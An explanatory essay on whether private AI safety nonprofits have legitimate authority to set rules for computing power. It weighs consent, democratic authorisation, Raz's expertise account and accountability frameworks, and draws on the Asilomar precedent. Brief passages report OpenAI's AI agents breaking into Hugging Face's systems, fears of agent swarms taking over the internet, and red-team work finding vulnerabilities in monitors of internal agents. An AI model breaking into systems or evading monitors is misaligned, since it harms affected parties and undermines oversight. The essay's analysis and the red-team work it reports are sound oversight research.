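# Whether private safety organisations may set the rules for AI computing power

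## Computing power and the people who write rules for it

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity that companies and researchers use to train and run AI systems. It is one of the main inputs to AI, along with data, algorithms and skilled people. Unlike the others, it consists of physical machines, which their owner can count, rent out or switch off. Governments have therefore begun to write rules about it, such as limits on which countries may buy the most advanced chips and requirements to report training runs above a certain size. AI companies write rules for their own conduct, and some safety nonprofits (private organisations whose stated purpose is to reduce severe risks from AI) propose rules for everyone. Nobody elected these nonprofits, and people disagree about whether they may set rules that bind others. Much of that disagreement depends on facts about the hardware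 and who controls it.

### From the chip to the user

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and both building it and using it come down to arithmetic. The unit of account is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition, say, or one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The total FLOP that a developer spends on training measures the size of the training run. Chips have a speed, in operations per second, and dividing the total by the speed gives the time a run takes. A cluster of chips that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to get through 10²⁶ operations, and somewhat longer in practice because real clusters do not sustain their full rated speed. (A US executive order of 2023, since repealed, used 10²⁶ operations as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.)

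Developers use computing power at two stages, training and inference. During training, chips process vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's numbers. During inference, they run the finished model to answer users' questions. One training run takes far more computing power than one answer, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference uses most of the total. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Inference's share has probably grown since. According to BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI, developers since 2024 have built "reasoning" models that do much more of their computing when a user asks something.

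A rule about very large training runs affects a small number of companies, whereas a rule about inference could affect anybody who uses AI. Sastry and colleagues nonetheless argue that rules on use alone would not protect against the most severe risks, because a thief or an insider can copy a finished model, each copy runs on a modest amount of hardware, and a regulator would struggle to find them all. They favour looking at training because a dangerous model is still hard to hide at that stage.

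Compute reaches the user through a short chain of firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that data centres use for AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. It prints the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Some developers own the data centres that house the chips, but many rent from compute providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business outside China. The developer uses the chips to train a model, then sells users access to it. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips at over 90% and TSMC's share of advanced contract manufacturing at about 90%. Those figures date from 2020 to 2023 and may have changed.

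At each link, the firm that holds the chips or the machines can refuse to pass them on.

### Four properties and three uses

Compute appeals to rule-makers, on this account, because of four properties that data, algorithms and talent do not share to the same degree.

Computing power is detectable. A server holding eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. An installation of that size requires permits, a power supply and a large building. However, a satellite image can show a data centre without revealing whether the machines inside are training an AI model or serving web pages, and an owner might build underground.

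Compute is also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging the network cable. An algorithm, by contrast, cannot be withdrawn once it is published, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed, while there is no comparable way to measure the skill of a research team. The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, which means that a government seeking to influence the world's supply of advanced chips has to persuade or command only a handful of firms.

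Rules of this kind could exempt most computing and need not cover games consoles or small university clusters. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where several of the paper's authors worked, data-centre AI chips in 2022 made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The link between compute and danger is a weaker part of the case, because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do and the relationship changes over time. BlueDot Impact reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years.

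Sastry and colleagues identify three uses for control over compute. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building what. Compute providers could report their largest customers to a regulator, and an international registry could track who owns advanced chips. The second is allocation, which means changing who gets compute. Governments can provide it, as the US and UK do by funding computing for academic researchers, or deny it, as the US has done since 2022 through export controls on chips bound for China. The third is enforcement, or responding to violations of laws or norms. The enforcement proposals are more speculative and include chips that work only in small groups and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run can start. Nobody has tried such hardware controls at scale, and Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of the ideas, if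 any, would be desirable.

They also leave open who should control compute. They call whoever is in charge a "policymaker", which they define as any "(ideally legitimate)" authority able to change norms, policies or laws, and they expressly include decision-makers at AI companies and standard-setting bodies. This is a reasonable shortcut for a paper about what is technically possible, but it means that the four properties make compute easier to control for anyone who gets hold of it, whether or not they have a right to it.

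### Five things that "setting rules" can mean

People who argue over whether private organisations "set the rules" for compute often mean different things by the phrase. It helps to distinguish five kinds of act, ordered here from least to most forceful.

| Power | What its holder does | What a developer faces if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Recommends a rule or publishes findings | Criticism |
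| Drafting | Writes text that a company or government may adopt as its own | Nothing, until someone with more power adopts the text |
| Attaching conditions to access | Supplies chips, or another thing the developer needs, only on stated terms | Loss of the supply |
| Certifying | Judges whether safeguards meet a standard, for others who rely on the verdict | No certificate, which hurts only as far as customers or the law require one |
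| Forbidding | Prohibits an act, whether or not the developer has agreed | Penalties, or a forced stop |

The Centre for the Governance of AI is a research nonprofit with an advisory role. Several of the 2024 compute paper's lead authors worked there, and others worked at OpenAI. Readers were not obliged to act on the paper.

An organisation can influence AI developers by drafting rules, even if it cannot enforce them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, proposed what it called Responsible Scaling Policies, under which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models grow more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the company's approach draws on that proposal, though METR could not make OpenAI adopt any of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, similarly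 develops shared safety practices that its members can adopt.

A compute provider has more power. Amazon Web Services can write terms into its contracts and cut off a customer who breaks them, which would immediately disrupt a developer in the middle of a training run. This power comes from possessing the machines, so the provider could enforce a bad rule as effectively as a good one.

Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety practices, are still mostly advisers rather than certifiers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a typical remit, in which Transluce spends six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and then offers "independent insights to the company and to the public". An unfavourable report could embarrass OpenAI, but the company holds no licence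 that depends on the report.

Legislatures can ban conduct, though they do not always use this power fully. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable current models), lets a company choose its own safety plan and then penalises it for breaking the plan or lying about it, according to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Fortune (2026) quoted Johnston after the group accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model. A private group could read the law, compare it with the company's conduct and complain in public, but any fine, potentially in the millions of dollars, would have to come through the state.

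### What safety nonprofits can do now

Safety nonprofits today give advice and draft rules, and leading companies have invited a few of them to look closely at their internal work. There is no public evidence that any nonprofit outside a developer can by itself forbid a training run.

METR is the case most likely to prove that wrong, since it now works inside two frontier developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access" and will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will also run two assessments at OpenAI, focused on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A nonprofit can hardly get closer to a frontier training run, but METR has only access. Gyges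 (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, contends that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges is hostile to the whole arrangement, but less hostile coverage agrees on this point. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the oversight as voluntary, on terms the companies still set.

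OpenAI's terms are the stricter of the two. The company has admitted four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of their teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. OpenAI responded in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

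The assessors do have some bargaining power. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says an essential part of the deal is that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A well-regarded evaluator can presumably refuse to let a developer use its name on worse terms, which attaches mild conditions to access. The developer can still decline and continue training.

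The closest thing to an exception is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under terms that Delaware News (2025) published when the state's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure, the committee can order safety measures, including stopping the release of a model that the company's own risk thresholds would have allowed. It appears to have used this authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model.

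It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. The published wording refers to release, though it also gives the committee oversight of model development. Not For Private Gain says that the committee has a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, which might cover training, but OpenAI has not released the document that defines the scope of that right. The campaign also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff. Even if the committee could stop a training run at OpenAI, the foundation would have no say over one at Google or Anthropic, because it doesn't control those companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of that company's directors, would likewise have no say over training at other companies.

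The developer, whoever holds the chips, and the state can each clearly stop a training run. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted its largest run on 28 August by its own decision. California's attorney general sued in November, and he wants a court order requiring the company to test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant. Its claims are allegations, but if the state wins, OpenAI will have to obey the order.

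Most of what safety nonprofits do now therefore needs little defence as an exercise of power. Anthropic invited METR in, OpenAI chose to borrow METR's ideas, and either company can change its mind. A nonprofit's rule is harder to justify when it affects people who never agreed to it. A compute provider might make the rule a condition of service for a rival developer, or a legislature might copy it into law and cause a user to lose access to a model. The question is then who may bind these developers and users, and on what grounds.

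## What gives an organisation the right to make rules

Suppose a safety nonprofit publishes a rule that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without outside evaluation, and a developer is planning a run twice that size. The developer's managers could find out whether the rule is sensible and whether the rest of the industry accepts it, and still not know whether the nonprofit has any right to tell them what to do. Philosophers and political scientists have proposed several grounds for such a right, and this rule does well on some and badly on others.

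### Being right, being accepted and having the right

Legitimacy here means the right to make rules for others. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call this the normative sense of the word. In the sociological sense, an institution is legitimate when people widely believe that it has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane say that ruling involves issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalising disobedience or rewarding obedience.

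Surveys can measure whether people believe an organisation is legitimate, but not whether that belief is correct. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes research in China in which respondents found policies more legitimate when they came in legal form. This held even for online censorship, and even without guaranteed rights or independent courts behind the law. A nonprofit might likewise seem more legitimate if it numbered its clauses and called the document a standard. Good performance doesn't guarantee public acceptance. Abiri points out that social media platforms gave far more people the means to publish, yet the public still came to question why a handful of firms should decide whose speech gets seen.

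Some scholars separate the two senses less sharply. Bernstein (2011) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that standards of legitimacy come from an interaction between wider social norms and the communities that must accept an institution's authority. AI developers, governments and users might then hold the nonprofit to different standards, and it would have to work out whose acceptance it needs.

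Being right about the facts does not give an organisation the right to make rules. A safety nonprofit may be correct that runs above 10²⁶ FLOP produce dangerous models. The danger gives the developer a good reason to have its model evaluated, but that reason would be just as good if anyone else had pointed it out. A legitimate authority gives people what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, which applies whether or not they think the particular rule is good. Their example is a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules and so has a reason to follow even those that seem pointless. Similarly, a legislature can have the right to set a threshold even if it sets a poor one.

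Legitimacy is also a lower standard than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, so if everyone withheld support from any institution that fell short of their own ideal, few institutions would work. Buchanan and Keohane say critics should aim to reform a legitimate but flawed institution rather than reject it.

### Consent

If the developer freely signs an agreement to follow the 10²⁶ rule, most of the difficulty goes away. Consent makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong, just as a neighbour may take your car if you have lent it to them. The agreement also gives the developer a reason to comply even when complying is inconvenient.

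Consent has to meet some conditions before it can give an organisation the right to make rules. Buchanan and Keohane require "substantial" voluntariness, and they doubt that a weak democracy's membership of the World Trade Organization qualifies, since staying out would harm the country so much. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that uninformed consent has doubtful value and that other people need to be able to tell whether someone has given or withdrawn consent. The developer's signature would therefore mean little if nobody had yet decided who the outside evaluators are or which findings would stop the run.

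A signature also binds only the signatory, so rivals stay free, and the developer can't agree on behalf of users who would lose access to a model. But if nobody could be bound without consent, the most reckless developer would hold a veto. Buchanan and Keohane reject a requirement that every state consent to a global institution because it would give tyrannies a veto. They add that an institution set up to restrain unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected to it. The parallel with AI is fairly close. If a training run endangers people who never agreed to the risk, the developer's refusal can't settle whether the rules bind it, but that doesn't show that the nonprofit is entitled to override the refusal.

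### Authorisation by voters

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks the right to govern should come from democratic authorisation. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they can't do the same to you. Any such power puts the people under it at risk of wrongful interference, places them below the power-holder, and takes away their control over decisions about their shared life. A vote does much to remedy this, because it makes the power-holder depend on the people it governs.

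He therefore puts separate questions about what power is used for, how its holder uses it and who holds it. Good answers to "what" and "how" don't answer "who". Lazar's illustration is a wise and benign dictator, whom the citizens still have good reason to overthrow "just because he's a dictator". (He keeps the word "legitimacy" for the "how" question and calls the right to exercise power "authority"; legitimacy as defined here takes in that right.)

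If a legislature enacts the 10²⁶ rule, developers who lobbied against it have to comply, even if a nonprofit wrote the first draft, because the authority belongs to the legislature. But if the statute refers to "the threshold that the nonprofit publishes from time to time", the nonprofit can change the law by publishing a new threshold.

Voters also have less control when decisions are delegated through several bodies. A legislature might tell a regulator to choose the threshold, and the regulator might adopt the nonprofit's figure without much thought. Buchanan and Keohane warn that in long chains of delegation like this, the popular will can become "so attenuated as to be merely nominal". Democracies also tend to neglect foreigners. An American rule about training runs would affect people in India who use the resulting models but have no vote in the United States. To address the loss of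 voter control, Lazar proposes an audit trail that lets anyone trace a decision back to the public through each body that authorised it. He imagines a town that secretly appoints a hundred litter wardens and keeps no record of their names. None of them can prove their appointment, so in his view the town has failed to give them any authority.

Lazar allows one exception to the requirement. A good enough end can justify using unauthorised power, provided that no less objectionable means would achieve something comparably valuable, and even then the objection doesn't entirely go away. This exception is bound to attract safety nonprofits, because they worry about catastrophe, but it is narrow. A nonprofit would have to show both that the danger is severe and that persuading developers and petitioning legislatures would not achieve a comparable result.

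### Authority from better judgement or better results

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons they already have if they follow its directives than if they judge each case for themselves. This account does not start from consent or votes. A patient who wants to get well, for example, does better by taking the dose the pharmacist specifies than by working it out alone. The directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the person, such as the patient's interest in recovering, and it then replaces the person's own weighing of those reasons. Somebody who weighs the directive alongside those reasons counts them twice. Raz's test applies person by person and subject by subject, so an organisation can have authority over a novice and none over an expert.

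This is probably the most promising basis for a safety nonprofit's authority. The developer already has strong reasons to avoid building something that causes a disaster, but with a rival a few months behind and a product to ship, it is a poor judge of its own safeguards. If the nonprofit's rule would lead the developer to act on those reasons more reliably than its own judgment would, the rule has authority over the developer, whether or not the developer has signed it.

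The nonprofit has authority over a developer only while following its rule serves the developer's reasons better than the developer's own judgment would. Because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today may soon take far less, and the rule would then not require anyone to evaluate it. A developer that stops for evaluation while others carry on may also lose the lead to a less careful competitor, in which case obeying the rule has not served its reasons well. The rule may only help if it binds everyone, so the nonprofit might need power over the whole industry before it could earn authority over any one company.

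Lazar rejects the idea that competence alone confers a right to rule. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, is more accommodating, at least for international law. He makes only the modest claim that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are not democratic and did not arise from agreement in free and fair conditions.

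People now often discuss this dispute in terms taken from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. His *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from decisions that reflect the will of the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that effectively promote their welfare. If six employees of a nonprofit chose the 10²⁶ threshold in a meeting, the rule has almost no input legitimacy, and its defenders have to argue that it effectively promotes people's welfare.

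A nonprofit that claims authority from its results will find them hard to demonstrate. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the evaluations may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. Lazar discusses a related case in medicine, where patients can sensibly accept a treatment that works for reasons nobody understands. Trials have measured the results, and patients generally have good grounds to trust doctors whose interests match their own. Nobody can run a randomised trial on rare disasters, so the nonprofit is asking for trust before the results exist.

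### A standard for bodies that no electorate controls

Buchanan and Keohane devised their standard for organisations such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council, which make rules across borders and answer to no electorate. They think the consent of states is too weak a test, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. A global democracy would be a better source of legitimacy, but nobody knows how to build one, so they propose three substantive criteria instead.

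Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. A rule about evaluating training runs meets this standard fairly easily. Comparative benefit means that the institution delivers what it exists to deliver, and that no feasible alternative would do significantly better, unless switching to it would be too burdensome. The nonprofit therefore has to compare itself with a public regulator as well as with having no rule. Institutional integrity means that the institution's conduct matches its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A nonprofit that waived evaluation for a developer it was friendly with would fail in the same way.

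An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the criteria it meets and the better it meets them. No single criterion is strictly necessary. An institution that falls short on one or two could still be legitimate if the alternatives were bad enough and it were able and willing to improve.

Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether an institution meets these criteria, but they can more easily see whether it withholds the information they need to judge. Buchanan and Keohane propose that persistent refusal to disclose this information should create a presumption of illegitimacy. Critics must also be able to challenge how the institution is judged and by whom. For the 10²⁶ rule, the nonprofit would have to publish how it arrived at the number and respond to people who think counting FLOP is the wrong approach.

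Applying this standard to a private nonprofit stretches it. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that need the consent of states for their design and major actions, and the standard presumes an institution illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent. Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. The United States, where many frontier developers are based, has a working legislature, so a nonprofit there can't easily argue that no electorate is available. That argument is stronger for a rule meant to bind developers in several countries.

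Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Arguing that a nonprofit may make the rules because Congress has not is a similar mistake.

### When software applies the rule

A cloud provider might enforce the 10²⁶ rule with code that counts a developer's operations and halts the job at the limit. Lazar's paper is mainly about this kind of power. He says that people govern when they decide on, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution functions. Software lets fewer people govern more people at once, often in ways that those affected can't inspect.

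Lazar's central demand is publicity, which means that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those in power have a right to their power and are using it properly. That person needs to know which rule the software applied, on what evidence and on whose authority, but doesn't need to understand every line of its code. In the compute case, someone would need to be able to check whether the provider had counted a restarted run twice. Where full disclosure would be dangerous, as it might be for an evaluation of a model's hacking skills, Lazar would let elected representatives receive the explanation in a secure setting.

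Enforcing a rule through software can also change the rule. Governments have left much of online copyright enforcement to digital platforms, which avoid liability by promptly removing infringing material and so tend to remove too much. Lazar says the platforms are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation. Similarly, a cloud provider that faced large fines for missing a training run above 10²⁶ operations might start halting jobs at half that size.

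Lazar gives two reasons why customers' acceptance of the terms of service doesn't settle whether a provider has the right to set them. One person's acceptance can burden others who accepted nothing, as when data that one user shares allows a company to draw inferences about somebody else. More seriously, consent counts only if there was a reasonable alternative, and for most people living without digital services is too great a hardship to be one. He grants consent some role but doubts that clearer forms or better information would make it enough. His argument applies unevenly to computing power, because a developer with its own data centres can refuse a cloud contract and a start-up may not be able to.

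### Answering for the rule afterwards

An organisation with the right to make a rule may still apply it badly, so someone needs to be able to hold it to account. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Later writers often shorten these conditions to information, debate and judgement.

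Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but they can expose a failure to a parliament that will act on it. Publishing documents is not enough for accountability, because it may be that no particular forum ever examines them. Consulting the public before making a rule is not accountability either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

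If the nonprofit posts its reasoning for the 10²⁶ threshold online and invites comments, it has been transparent and has consulted people, but it is not yet accountable. It becomes accountable when, for example, a developer it stopped can appeal to an independent panel that can question the evaluators and overturn the decision. It matters just as much who holds the nonprofit to account. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, which did little for the people living under its policies. Accountability only to funders would likewise do little for the people affected by the nonprofit's rules.

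Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, folds Bovens's conditions into a rubric for grading whole AI governance arrangements. It covers six dimensions:

- legitimacy: does the arrangement justify its decisions in terms that those subject to them could reasonably accept?
- accountability: do information, debate and judgement all operate, with an independent forum?
- corrigibility: can outsiders correct or halt the AI system?
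- non-domination: can affected people effectively contest decisions?
- subsidiarity: does authority sit at a level where it can work, with room for self-determination?
- resilience: does the arrangement survive the failure of one of its parts?

Each dimension is graded strong, adequate, strained or failing. "Strong" means that working institutions meet the requirement, and "failing" means that its core is unmet and no mechanism exists to meet it. The US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices is graded "strong" for accountability and corrigibility because the agency can recall a product. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, fails on corrigibility because it can't compel disclosure or block a release. Frontier developers' voluntary commitments do worst, failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience.

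If cloud providers enforced the 10²⁶ rule on the nonprofit's behalf, corrigibility would improve because someone outside the developer could stop a run. Resilience would suffer if only one evaluator were approved. The grade for legitimacy depends on how one reads the rubric. Rost's question is about public reasons, which a conscientious nonprofit could supply, but the detailed indicators assign "failing" to private decision-makers who exercise quasi-governmental power without democratic authorisation or accountability to those affected. A private body could therefore explain itself well and still fail, so critics who cite such a grade against nonprofits are relying partly on an assumption built into the scale.

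Rost's rubric is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. Rost designed it and did all the grading alone, and the paper calls for independent raters to repeat the work. The paper's account of voluntary commitments describes a time when developers reported on themselves with no outside verification. METR's access to Anthropic has since improved the flow of information, though METR still can't impose consequences.

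### The 10²⁶ rule as advice and as a command

If the nonprofit only recommends its rule, it is not ruling in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, because it doesn't penalise anyone for refusing. It needs nobody's signature or vote to publish an opinion. Like any adviser, it does owe readers some things, including its evidence for choosing 10²⁶ over 10²⁵, the names of its funders and a frank account of its uncertainty. Advice from a respected group can still be power in Lazar's broad sense, since it shapes what legislators and engineers believe while they have little influence over the group. But he allows the standards to relax when the stakes are low, and anybody who disagrees with the advice can ignore it.

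Much more is necessary when a refusal would stop the developer's training run. Someone entitled to adopt the rule must do so, either the developer, through an agreement it could have declined, or a legislature. Raz's ground might be enough without either, but only with evidence, open to independent checking, that the nonprofit judges these risks better than the developer does. The rule would also need clearer wording. A brief review by a friendly consultant could currently count as "outside evaluation", and the rule doesn't say whether a bad result would stop anything. The developer needs advance notice, reasons for any refusal and an appeal to someone other than the nonprofit. Users who might lose access to a model, and members of the public exposed to the risk, need some way to contest the rule itself. Someone must also be able to change the threshold, or replace the nonprofit if it does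 the job badly.

| Test | Question about a binding rule | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Did those bound agree, knowing the terms and with a reasonable alternative? | Refusing would have put them out of business |
| Democratic authorisation | Can anyone trace the rule back to voters? | A private body can change the rule on its own |
| Better judgement (Raz) | Do those bound serve their own reasons better by obeying? | They judge the risk at least as well themselves |
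| Input and output (Scharpf) | Who decided, and does the rule work? | Insiders decided, and nobody can measure the results |
| Global standard (Buchanan and Keohane) | Does the body avoid serious injustice, beat the alternatives and keep to its own procedures? | It withholds the information needed to tell |
| Publicity (Lazar) | Can a competent citizen check how the rule-maker uses its power, and by what right? | Only the operator knows why a run stopped |
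| Accountability (Bovens) | Must the rule-maker answer to a forum, with possible consequences? | It publishes reports but faces no one who can act on them |
| Six-part rubric (Rost) | Where is the whole arrangement strained or failing? | No mechanism exists to meet a core requirement |

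## The case for rules written by safety researchers

Safety law usually follows accidents. A drug injures patients or a bridge collapses, and a legislature then writes rules to prevent the next disaster. People who want safety researchers to write the rules for AI argue that this order of events may be too dangerous. Their argument has four premises:

1. The worst harms from frontier AI may be irreversible, so the rules have to exist before the first disaster.
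2. Legislatures move too slowly to write those rules in time.
3. Few people understand frontier models well enough to write good rules.
4. Most of those people work for companies that profit from moving fast, whereas safety nonprofits have no model to sell.

On this argument, safety researchers, especially those at nonprofits, should write the rules at least until a public body is ready to. None of the premises is about votes or consent, so any authority the researchers have must come from something else.

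### Where the authority would come from

Some people inside the companies hold a very strong form of the first premise. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams. Nobody can check this figure, but the premise requires only that the risk be large enough to worry about. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the less extreme example of a swarm of AI agents, which he feared could take over the internet within six to twelve months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The world could probably recover from that, so his example is better evidence that the risk is urgent than that it is irreversible.

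If the premise is true, it supports an appeal to Lazar's exception, under which a good enough end can justify power that nobody authorised. But the premise is only a reason for somebody to act early, and doesn't show why a nonprofit should be the one to do it.

The premise that legislatures are slow is meant to fill this gap. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In the autumn of 2026, for example, members of Congress had introduced or announced several bills on frontier AI when the Speaker of the House sent representatives home to campaign for the midterm elections. More than 100 Democrats had urged him to cancel the recess. Common Dreams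 expected no legislation before January 2027.

In Buchanan and Keohane's terms, this is a claim of comparative benefit, that the nonprofit does better than any feasible alternative. The claim no longer holds once a capable public body exists, and it can easily become duty dumping. Amodei himself doesn't conclude that private experts should rule. The Decoder reports that he wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft.

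Raz's kind of authority, in which people do better by following a directive than by judging for themselves, is based on knowledge. METR's *Updates* provide some evidence that outsiders can find what a developer has missed. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where one of METR's employees had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Both companies had strong reasons to find these vulnerabilities themselves. A developer might well do better, then, to follow METR's instructions on the security of monitoring systems. But Raz's authority applies subject by subject, and someone who can find vulnerabilities in a monitoring system may have no special skill in deciding how many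 FLOP a rule should specify.

The premise about commercial stakes also supports authority of Raz's kind, because it gives a reason to distrust the developer's own judgement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at such a preference when he said, after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

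A nonprofit is not competing in the AI race, but it still has donors, a reputation and a worldview to defend, and critics dispute METR's independence in particular. A nonprofit's position still differs from that of a commercial assessor. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic was discussing other pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

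The last two premises are hard to satisfy together. The people who know most about a frontier model are usually those who built it, and they have a commercial stake in it. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what outside evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. A nonprofit can close this gap only with the company's permission, so its best claim to authority over the company depends partly on the company's goodwill.

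### Asilomar

The usual precedent for rules written by researchers comes from biology. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, to set up a committee that would assess the risks and write guidelines.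 NIH set one up that October.

The following February, roughly 140 people, most of them biologists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause and to match precautions to the estimated danger. Researchers could do low-risk work in a fairly ordinary laboratory, but riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. They also agreed to postpone a few experiments. NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its NIH funding.

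Asilomar is good evidence that experts can spot a danger early and restrain themselves before anyone gets hurt. As far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to the pause. The pause was also easy to justify, because Berg and his colleagues were giving up their own experiments and only asking others to do the same. Even so, Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private.

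It is much weaker evidence that private experts should go on making the rules. The scientists asked a public body to take over in the letter that announced the pause, and the public body did so within two years. NIH had a committee in place about three months after the letter appeared, so this part of government, at least, was not slow. (Congress was. It considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none.)

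The precedent also fits safety nonprofits less well than it fits AI companies. Berg could stop his own experiments, but METR does not train frontier models, so it has no equivalent work to stop. NIH had leverage over university laboratories because they depended on its grants, but its guidelines did not bind private companies, and the leading AI developers are private companies.

### What researchers have asked for on compute

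Researchers who want limits on compute can ask a government to act, restrain themselves, or claim the right to impose a rule. In almost everything they have published, they ask a government to act.

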